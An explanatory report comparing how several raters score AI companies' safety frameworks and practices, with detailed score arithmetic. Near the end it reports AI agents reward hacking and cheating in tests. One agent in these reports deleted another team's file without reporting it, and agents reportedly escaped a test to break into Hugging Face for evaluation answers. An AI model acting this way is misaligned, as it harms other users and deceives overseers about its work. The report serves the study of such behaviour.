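SaferAI therefore uses judgment to decide how much to penalize vague wording, rather than deducting a fixed amount. On some criteria, a company can also make up for a weak promise by committing to an outside audit, since an auditor can check what the company does.

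### Working out the totals

The researchers weight each criterion by how important they think it is. Anthropic's score for risk identification shows how this works. Its framework got 50% for covering the known risks and 25% for explaining why it leaves some out, which average 37.5%. It got 0% for finding unknown risks. Its marks for modelling how risks could turn into harm combine to 28.5%. Known risks and modelling each count for 40% of the dimension, and unknown risks for 20%:

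0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

The study rounds this to 26%. The four dimensions count equally, so a company's total is the plain average of its four scores.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% |
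| **Total** | **34%** | **33%** | **18%** |

Anthropic's four scores average 34.25% and OpenAI's average 33.25%. The companies ranked below G42 are Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon and Microsoft (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on two of the four dimensions. It did better on risk identification mainly because its framework covers more of the known risks and gives better reasons for leaving others out. Anthropic scored slightly higher on risk treatment. It was the only company to say how often it would repeat its tests in terms of both time and the computing power used in training, which earned it one of the study's rare marks of 100%.

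Anthropic came first overall because of its 14-point lead in governance. Besides the risk officer, SaferAI credited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the only clear example of an oversight body outside a company's board. Anthropic also got 90% for the protections it promises to staff who raise concerns, which include anonymous reporting and a commitment to set up a policy against retaliation. OpenAI got 25%. SaferAI gave credit for the promise of a retaliation policy, while FLI's reviewers in December 2025 looked for the published policy.

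OpenAI got 90% for having a board committee on safety and security that can demand information from the company's leaders. Anthropic, whose board has no such committee, got 25%.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how much weight SaferAI gives governance, which counts for 25% of the total. OpenAI would have come first if governance had counted for less than about 19%, and with governance left out it would have scored 32.7% to Anthropic's 29.3%. There is a good case for the 25% weight, since even a careful plan needs somebody with the authority to carry it out.

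The ranking also depends on small judgments. Explaining why some risks are left out counts for 5% of a company's total score. OpenAI got 50% on this criterion, and a mark of 75% would have added 1.25 points to its total, enough to overtake Anthropic.

The study's figures are not fully consistent either. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the results table but 39% in the discussion, and the higher figure would tie it with Anthropic at a total of 34.25%. The appendix, because of an error or a revision, lists OpenAI's risk analysis score as 25% instead of 28%, which would lower its total to 32.5%. Anthropic's one-point lead is too small to show that its framework was better than OpenAI's. Both companies scored almost twice the median, clearly ahead of the rest.

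### The peer ceiling

A low score could mean that SaferAI asks for more than any company can deliver. To check this, Stelling and colleagues calculated a peer ceiling by taking the highest mark any company had earned on each of the 65 criteria and combining those marks using the normal weights. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have Anthropic's risk officer, OpenAI's advisory group, G42's management committee on risk, and Amazon's detailed model security measures.

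The study's summary puts the peer ceiling at 51%, but its table of results puts it at 54% and its appendix at 52%. The three figures differ only because of risk analysis:

| Dimension | Best single company | Ceiling in the summary | Ceiling in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 54% |
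| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 75% |
| **Average of the four** | | **51%** | **54%** |

The 54% is almost certainly correct. The summary's 28% for risk analysis equals OpenAI's score, and the appendix's 30% equals the score it gives Meta. A ceiling can equal one company's score only if no other company beats it on any criterion. But G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a dangerous model must be, while Meta scored 75% and OpenAI scored 10%.

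The appendix also has the numbers needed to check the calculation. Taking the best mark on each criterion gives 23% for setting a risk tolerance, which counts for 35% of the dimension, and 48% for turning that tolerance into thresholds, which counts for 65%. The weighted total is 39%. The lower figures probably come from using the best company's score for the whole dimension instead.

The mistake affects one of the study's arguments. Stelling and colleagues compare the ceiling with the median to see how much companies could learn from each other. In governance the gap is 55 points, which suggests that good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis they report a gap of only 11 points and suggest that good methods may not have been invented yet. With a ceiling of 39%, that gap is 22 points. It is still the smallest of the four gaps, but companies could learn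 twice as much from each other as the study suggests.

Anthropic could raise its score by about 20 points by adopting what other companies have already put in writing. The largest gain would be in governance, from 49% to 75%. These potential gains are decent evidence that Anthropic's framework could be better, but weaker evidence about what would work in practice. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

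Even the imaginary company would miss nearly half the available marks, because on some criteria no real company has anything to copy. For example, all twelve companies got 0% for committing to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

### How Anthropic's score has changed

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a five-point scale and covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research. Anthropic scored 2.2. Later that month, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score to 1.9 because the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

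Anthropic thought the revision had improved the policy. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes "a more flexible and nuanced approach", with new thresholds for dangerous abilities and better procedures for judging whether safeguards were adequate. The company also said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

SaferAI tends to mark down this kind of flexibility. The 2025 study scored version 2.2 of the RSP, which came out seven months after the revision, and its comments give some examples. The policy describes security for Anthropic's less dangerous models in detail, from its offices to its suppliers, but for more dangerous models it mostly describes the results that security should achieve. It also keeps the clause that ties Anthropic's safeguards to its competitors' behaviour.

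Stelling and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a safety framework. A company can use it to work out how to manage risks that nobody has managed before, which is easier if the framework leaves room to change course. Outsiders can also use it to hold the company to its commitments, but vague terms make that harder. SaferAI's criteria mostly reward frameworks that serve this second purpose.

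The downgrade is some of the best evidence that SaferAI's ratings don't simply repeat Anthropic's reputation, because it came within weeks of a change in the policy's text.

SaferAI introduced the 65 criteria and the percentage scale in July 2025. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic's earlier score of 1.9 out of 5 would be 38%, but the drop to 35% doesn't show that its policy got worse, because SaferAI had changed both the criteria and the evidence it counted. OpenAI also overtook Google DeepMind for second place. The new method may have contributed, since Google DeepMind's safety research no longer counted and its framework made few firm commitments.

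The further drop from 35% to 34% in the larger study is probably due to recalculation. The study's appendix still gives Anthropic 35%.

### What the scores can say about version 3.0

The researchers didn't score version 3.0 of the RSP, which came out after they finished their assessment, but they credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its pause commitment. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons when they weakened their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 34% should not be quoted as its view of Anthropic's current policy.

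Anthropic's old pause commitment added about 1.6 points to its total score. The study gave Anthropic 50% for its policy on halting development, a mark that three other companies matched and none beat, and this criterion counts for 3.25% of the total. With a mark of 0% and the rest of the policy unchanged, Anthropic's total would have fallen to 32.6%, just below OpenAI's.

Other parts did change. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, which could earn extra marks for governance. But it already had at least 75% for publishing risk assessments, sharing information with governments and arranging outside audits, so it had limited room to improve. It could lose more marks on thresholds. As Williams and Freund explain, the old RSP matched levels of capability with the safeguards that each would require, and SaferAI's criteria for risk analysis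 reward that structure. Together, the criteria on thresholds and the reasoning that links them count for 13% of the total, four times as much as the pause.

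## What did AI Lab Watch measure, and why did it stop?

AI Lab Watch scored seven AI companies on what they were publicly doing to prevent a catastrophe from their future models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, and the other four 5% or less. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the site alone, stopped maintaining it that September and didn't give a reason.

### The first version

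Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. His list of actions for developers included letting outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities.

Stein-Perlman was slow to give companies credit. One reader suggested rewarding Google DeepMind for giving the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release. He replied that the institute seemed to have received only a version with its safety training and filters in place, which makes it harder to learn what the model could do without them. Another reader thought OpenAI deserved credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its team working on controlling superhuman AI. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and that this might be quite a small amount by 2027.

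Readers also criticized the site's criteria, which marked companies down for releasing their models' weights even if a company had a sound process for deciding when a release was safe. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw.

He had wanted the site to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that it wouldn't. He thought a scorecard could do that only if its criteria were more widely accepted and focused less on human extinction, recognised experts did the scoring, and a credible organisation promoted it. He expected somebody else to build one soon, and FLI's first Index came out that December.

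Stein-Perlman kept going anyway, and in May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one he had written from scratch, so you can't tell from the 2024 and 2025 scores whether a company improved. The site also had reference pages on the companies, including one on their lobbying and a tracker of their safety research that FLI reused.

### From an action to a percentage

AI Lab Watch (2025) grouped its criteria into seven categories.

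| Category | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether its models have dangerous abilities or are close to having them, and prepare to check how they will act when the stakes are high |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and get around safety measures to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers with access and mentoring |
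| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers from causing a catastrophe with its models |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research |
| Sharing risk information | Tell others about incidents, risks and what its models can do |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous abilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult |

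Stein-Perlman scored each company on each criterion. He weighted the criteria by how important he thought they were for safety at the time and how much they could reveal about a company, then weighted the categories the same way to get a total.

A company that earned full marks for every action on the list would score 100%, but it could still be unsafe. The site warned that the list was incomplete and that some important things were hard to measure. Its description of its method also doesn't define partial marks, whereas SaferAI defines each of its seven levels.

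### The scores

The table gives the site's scores as of 13 July 2025, about two months before Stein-Perlman stopped.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
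| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Anthropic's total works out as follows:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.47

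The same calculation reproduces the other totals, apart from a small rounding difference for DeepSeek.

Anthropic earned nearly four-fifths of its points from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind scored higher in three categories: planning (26% to 14%), scheming (8% to 3%) and security (5% to 3%). These categories make up 39% of the total score, but Google DeepMind's lead in them was worth only about two points overall because both companies scored so low on scheming and security.

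The top three would have kept the same order if Stein-Perlman had weighted all seven categories equally, with Anthropic scoring about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. None of the categories is about corporate structure, so Anthropic came first here without a separate grade for the governance arrangements that gave it the lead in SaferAI's study.

The security scores are hard to interpret. In 2024, a reader said that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find criteria that would capture it from public information. In 2025, Google DeepMind came out ahead, but by only two points out of 100. The category measures protection against hackers that no company was planning to withstand. According to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a listing of Stein-Perlman's newsletter, he wrote that companies' published policies aimed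 only for levels 3 to 4 on a security scale by the research organisation RAND, where 5 is the highest, and called this "very inadequate".

A copy of the site from after the closure has later marks for the first five categories, all within five points of July's. Google DeepMind still led on scheming (8% to 4%) and security (5% to 3%). With July's weights, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind across these five categories grew from 5.4 points to 6.7. Meta and xAI both rose from 1% to 6% for risk assessment. xAI's mark probably rose because it had published its safety framework and first model card in August, although Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful".

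### The argument about the numbers

Stein-Perlman told visitors that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he stood behind the words more than the numbers. When he announced the new version, readers asked why, then, he had put the numbers at the centre of the page. The first was Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, the highest-scoring company. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were "much better than any substitute that currently exists". He thought they carried a lot of information, and he didn't know of a design that would make them less prominent without losing that information.

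Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's practices but called it silly to give a score "based on guesswork". When others disagreed, Lindström asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and three months later nobody in the discussion had answered.

A reader can't tell what Google DeepMind did to earn 5% for security instead of 3%, or whether a second person using the same evidence would have given it 10%. Reporting such scores to the nearest percentage point suggests more precision than one person's judgment can have.

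Larger differences are more trustworthy. With everything else unchanged, Anthropic would have kept first place unless its risk assessment score had fallen from 44% to about 20%. The gap between the top three companies and the other four is wider still. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, also defended the scores because they showed readers where companies differed most or did especially badly, and readers could click on a score to see the text behind it. This is a good use for rough numbers, but it doesn't help someone who sees "27%" in a presentation without the reasons for it.

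### AI Safety Claims

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman also launched a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which looked closely at the tests for dangerous abilities in companies' system cards. It gave no scores and was narrower than the scorecard, which covered everything a company did. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* described the new site as almost the only analysis of these tests.

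Many of its criticisms concerned elicitation, testers' efforts to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools or several attempts. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives an extreme case from Meta. The company tested its models' hacking abilities, got low scores, and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity in their current form. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation in its next version, but used the same method.

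Anthropic had a similar problem. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that the previous model had scored 21%. But METR had already got 51% from that previous model, so the change of tester apparently made ten times as much difference as the new model. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable because of differences in its infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he hadn't investigated how METR reported its results. Still, he thought that if elicitation explained most of the gap, Anthropic's results were "pretty meaningless".

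Stein-Perlman also questioned how Anthropic counted successes on a test of software engineering. Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each task, although it had earlier planned to allow ten and count any success. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic had earlier reasoned that developers could probably improve such a model easily, so it should count as nearly able to do the task. He agreed, but noted that someone reasonable at Anthropic did not.

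He mostly objected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't justify the conclusions they drew from their test results. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI concluded that its models didn't yet give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but it didn't explain why or say what result would have led to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of the twelve hardest challenges in a hacking test, which set off the company's early warning. Google DeepMind didn't say how it would decide that a model had become dangerous. xAI had not done any such tests.

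AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, extended this verdict to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in general. These findings help explain why Anthropic's mark for risk assessment was the highest but only 44%. Anthropic tested more than its competitors, but outsiders couldn't always trust what the tests appeared to show.

Companies then changed their argument. By August, four said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, but that safeguards kept the risk down. Stein-Perlman began to examine the safeguards as well. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI "and especially Anthropic" with decent evidence that their protections against misuse were fairly robust. It adds that misuse is a much easier problem than theft by governments or models with aims of their own.

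### The end of the site

In September 2025, Stein-Perlman put a notice on AI Lab Watch saying that he no longer maintained the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. His last post for the site's newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, came out the same month and doesn't mention the closure. The post rates Anthropic's policy recommendations as better for safety than other companies', but describes Anthropic as basically opposing regulation that goes beyond transparency.

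Stein-Perlman probably just moved on to other work, though the evidence is indirect. In October he was writing about political donations, and his forum profile came to describe him as researching donation opportunities and to list AI Lab Watch as a previous project. At the launch in 2024, he had said that feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the site or mostly dropped it. By mid-2025 he doubted the value of some of what he was checking. When asked why companies' test reports mattered, he replied that perhaps they didn't, since he did not expect the results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

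Working alone let him publish a critique of xAI's framework about two weeks after it came out, whereas FLI's readers have to wait for the next edition. It also let him say openly that he disliked his own numbers, which an organisation seeking influence might find harder.

But every mark and weight in the scorecard depended on his judgment, so nobody could simply take over and produce comparable scores. In 2024 he had asked for an institution to host the site, but he was still running it himself when he stopped, while FLI's Index has continued through several changes to its panel. AI Lab Watch's scores have not changed since September 2025, so they don't show whether Anthropic would have lost points for dropping its commitment to pause five months later.

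## Do the ratings agree on which company comes first?

The ratings mostly agree. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic first, and so did two groups that graded something narrower. But OpenAI came first in a study of companies' promises to the White House, and IBM came first by a wide margin in a transparency index. OpenAI's newest model also cheats less often than Anthropic's in one set of independent tests.

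Each of the four narrower ratings checks companies against a different list. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' policies against 42 recommended safety practices that the UK government published in late 2023 (*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked whether sixteen companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at the AI Seoul Summit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept promises they first made in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 100 items each company disclosed about its leading model and its business.

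| Rating | Evidence from | Companies | First place | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | To June 2026 | 9 | Anthropic | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 2.28 out of 4.3 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 2025 | 12 | Anthropic | 34% | 33% |
| AI Lab Watch | To July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic | 27% | 17% |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | October 2023 | 6 | Anthropic | 82% | 74% |
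| The Midas Project | To February 2025 | 16 | Anthropic | B- | B- or lower |
| Wang and colleagues | To December 2024 | 16 | OpenAI | 80% | 83% |
| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | 13 | IBM (95 out of 100) | 46 out of 100 | 35 out of 100 |

### Two more first places for Anthropic

The UK government published its list of practices on 27 October 2023, and the companies released their policies the same day at the government's request. In a quick review, fifteen researchers then gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for each it did not meet. Anthropic's 82% comes to about 69 of the 84 possible points, six more than Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which tied for second.

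Anthropic owed much of that lead to timing. Part of the list covered "responsible capability scaling", which means planning what to do as models become more dangerous. Anthropic had published its RSP the month before, and none of the other five had published a comparable policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues say this is the main area where Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points. All three have since published frameworks, so Anthropic no longer has that advantage.

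Most of the points Anthropic lost were for data. It seems to have thought that the government was asking only about users' data, so it didn't describe how it collects and audits the rest of its training data. The reviewers could score only the answer they had, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had understood the question.

The Midas Project graded sixteen companies on the Seoul promise after its deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not fully met the promise, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. But SaferAI scores the same kind of document, so this result adds less to SaferAI's than a test of something else would. Both groups also complained that companies' thresholds for dangerous risk were vague.

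### Where Anthropic came second and fourth

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They gave a point only when the company itself had published enough evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still get no point for it. OpenAI scored 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22.

OpenAI earned four points that Anthropic missed, for limiting which staff can access a model's weights, protecting privacy, supporting the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and supporting education and training. Anthropic earned three that OpenAI missed, for having a programme to detect insider threats and for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

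Two of OpenAI's four extra points came from a commitment to help with "society's greatest challenges", for which Anthropic got none of the three available points. That commitment has little to do with preventing harm from a company's own models, though it may be worthwhile. If those three points were left out of the scoring, Anthropic would have led 24 to 23.

The researchers' disagreements were also much larger than the gap between the companies. Two people scored every item separately and initially disagreed on 117 of 480, or about seven per company. They settled these by discussion, but a slightly different reading of one item could have produced a tie, so this study doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic did.

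A company's mark on a single topic also depends heavily on how strict the standard is. Anthropic got 67% for the security of its models' weights in this study, but only 3% for security in AI Lab Watch. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of fairly basic measures, such as a secure place to store the weights, while AI Lab Watch assessed how companies were preparing for the world's best hackers.

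IBM's lead in the transparency index is too large to be explained by a few borderline scoring decisions. Wan and colleagues put 34 of their 100 items under "upstream" resources, which include the sources of a model's training data, the pay of people who produce that data, and the energy and water that training uses. IBM got all 34 points and Anthropic got three, which accounts for 31 points of IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic. IBM also leads on the remaining 66 items, by 61 to 43.

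Anthropic chose to keep most of the upstream information private. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company considers its main data sources and the size of its training data proprietary. It lost the point on data workers because it describes their protections but not their pay.

Disclosure of this kind matters to authors whose work went into the data and to people who live near data centres, among others, but it reveals little about whether a company could contain a dangerous model. IBM, for example, met only 16 of the 30 items in the White House study, and got no points for testing its models for dangers or for securing their weights.

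Anthropic came fourth, behind IBM and two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index generally scored higher. OpenAI did so, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's report from public documents, but Anthropic still scored higher than OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed 13 more items, along with everything OpenAI disclosed except a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on how long the company keeps users' data.

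The large developers all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Changes to the index may explain part of this shift, since only nine of the 100 items stayed the same in 2025.

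### Disagreements below first place

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch agree less about the companies ranked below Anthropic. Only five companies appear in all three ratings. The table uses FLI's December 2025 edition, the one closest in time to the other two ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | 27% |
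| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 3% |

AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, mostly because of its scores for research and planning. Those two categories gave Google DeepMind a 4.2-point advantage, more than its overall lead of 3.6. SaferAI doesn't count research, and it gave OpenAI 35% for governance and Google DeepMind 11%.

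Meta is a stranger case, because SaferAI put it one point above Google DeepMind while the other two raters put it far below. Stelling and colleagues attributed this to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework is unusually specific about how a model could cause a disaster. For example, it describes an attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network without human help. Meta got 41% for this kind of modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, while Google DeepMind got no more than 29%. Google DeepMind also lost marks for vague wording. The other two raters give credit for research and for the tests that companies report, and Google DeepMind is much stronger in both.

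That explanation is only partly right, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also grades companies' safety frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's four headings. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+, so the two raters disagreed even when they were grading largely the same thing. One likely reason is that SaferAI marks down vague wording, while FLI's reviewers can decide how much it matters. By July 2026, after Meta published a more detailed framework, the gap had shrunk to a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta.

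Investors have also faced conflicting ratings of corporate social responsibility. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that grade large companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

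They then split the disagreement into three causes. Differences in scope, where one agency grades something that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Differences in weight, where agencies grade the same things but weight them differently, accounted for only 6%. The largest share, 56%, came from measurement, where two agencies assess the same thing and reach different results. For example, two agencies may both grade how a company treats its workers, but one counts lawsuits while the other measures staff turnover.

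If two raters disagree only because they differ in scope, a buyer can choose the one that covers what the buyer cares about. If they measure the same thing differently, at least one may be measuring it badly, and the buyer can't easily tell which. The two grades for Meta's framework seem to reflect a difference in measurement.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general opinion of a company affected the marks it gave that company in particular categories. Similarly, an FLI reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's research may read its framework more generously. Anthropic could benefit in the same way, and outsiders can't check whether this happens.

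The AI raters seem to agree more than those agencies did. The rank correlation for the five companies in the table is 0.8 between FLI and AI Lab Watch and 0.7 for each of the other two pairs. But five companies are too few for a reliable comparison. If FLI's July 2026 scores replace the December ones, Meta moves above xAI, and that one change raises FLI's correlation with both other raters to 0.9.

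### Tests of the models themselves

Gray Swan grades models instead of companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test for reward hacking, where an AI agent uses a trick that looks like success instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and published how often each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

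OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), three more OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. This order is unusual, because every company rating in this comparison except the White House study puts Anthropic level with or ahead of OpenAI.

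An earlier set of tests had a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, asked models to find a hidden piece of text by hacking within set limits, and counted how often they broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Each model had 475 runs, so Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 11 fewer runs than the best OpenAI model, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were also older than those in Gray Swan's test, and the tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they make it hard to say that one company's models are generally more honest.

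Models from the same company can also behave very differently. In Gray Swan's test, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google DeepMind's C in the FLI Index is a grade for the whole company, so it wouldn't help a buyer choose between the two models.

However, a buyer who looked only at the cheating test would miss a lot about the company. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA gives this as an example of reward hacking, but OpenAI also failed to contain its own agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score in December is good evidence of how that model behaves on such tasks, but weak evidence of how well OpenAI would contain a model that behaved worse.

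### How much the agreement proves

Agreement among the safety raters is more convincing than a single rating, but it would be more convincing still if each rater had used different evidence. They all rely heavily on the documents that companies publish, so if Anthropic's documents make its practices look better than they are, several raters could make the same mistake.

Some raters also use each other's work. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) the four headings and the evidence it had collected on companies' frameworks. For its existential safety domain, FLI used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and added newer papers and more companies. FLI's reviewers still decided every grade, but a mistake or omission in the borrowed material could affect two ratings.

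Some people also worked on more than one rating. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch co-wrote the 2023 review that put Anthropic first. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. Anthropic's five first places therefore count as fewer than five separate findings.

The borrowed material doesn't explain Anthropic's lead in the FLI Index, however. Without the two domains that use it, Anthropic would have averaged 3.04 in December 2025, OpenAI 2.58 and Google DeepMind 2.22. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would have grown from 0.36 to 0.46. Anthropic also came first in December 2024, before FLI adopted SaferAI's headings.

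Anthropic came first in every rating except the White House study and the transparency index, the two with the fewest links to the other ratings. Both also cover many things that have little to do with catastrophic risk, and these account for OpenAI's one-point lead and most of IBM's. The two results therefore don't show that Anthropic wins only among raters who share evidence and ideas. A fairer test would be a rating of the same risks by people who had no connection to the other raters and had access to the companies' internal information.

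## Why does the top-ranked company still get low grades?

Anthropic gets low grades because raters grade it against fixed standards that no AI company meets. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticised it on six main points, three of which apply to all nine companies they graded. Its grade in one domain, existential safety, lowers its overall grade from a B- to a C+.

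### Safety tests without an outside check

Reviewers wrote that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". In such an audit, outside experts check whether the company ran its tests for dangerous abilities properly and drew the right conclusions. FLI's staff found no mention of such a check at any of the nine companies.

Anthropic lets outsiders run their own tests before a release. For Claude Opus 4.7, the model FLI assessed, the grading sheet lists only the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested early versions for hacking ability and signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had five organisations test GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind had three test Gemini 3.1 Pro. But more testers don't guarantee more independence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay their testers, and OpenAI's testers finished after the company's own staff were already using the model widely.

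Despite this criticism, FLI praised Anthropic for promising third-party audits. But the yearly review promised in the RSP covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company followed every step without checking whether its biology tests were any good. Version 3.0 requires a fuller outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version leaves out important information.

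The missing audit directly limits Anthropic's grade for risk assessment, which was a C+. On FLI's scale, an A requires independent review, a B allows "limited external review", and a C describes partial assessments with "little external input".

The reviewers' second criticism was that Anthropic ran no human uplift trial on Opus 4.7. Such a trial compares people attempting a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which shows whether they can use the information it provides. Anthropic had run two trials on the previous model, Opus 4.6, including one that asked experts with PhDs to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, it relied on automated tests and on experts probing the model. None of the other eight companies reported a trial of its flagship model either.

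### Vague thresholds and a conditional pause

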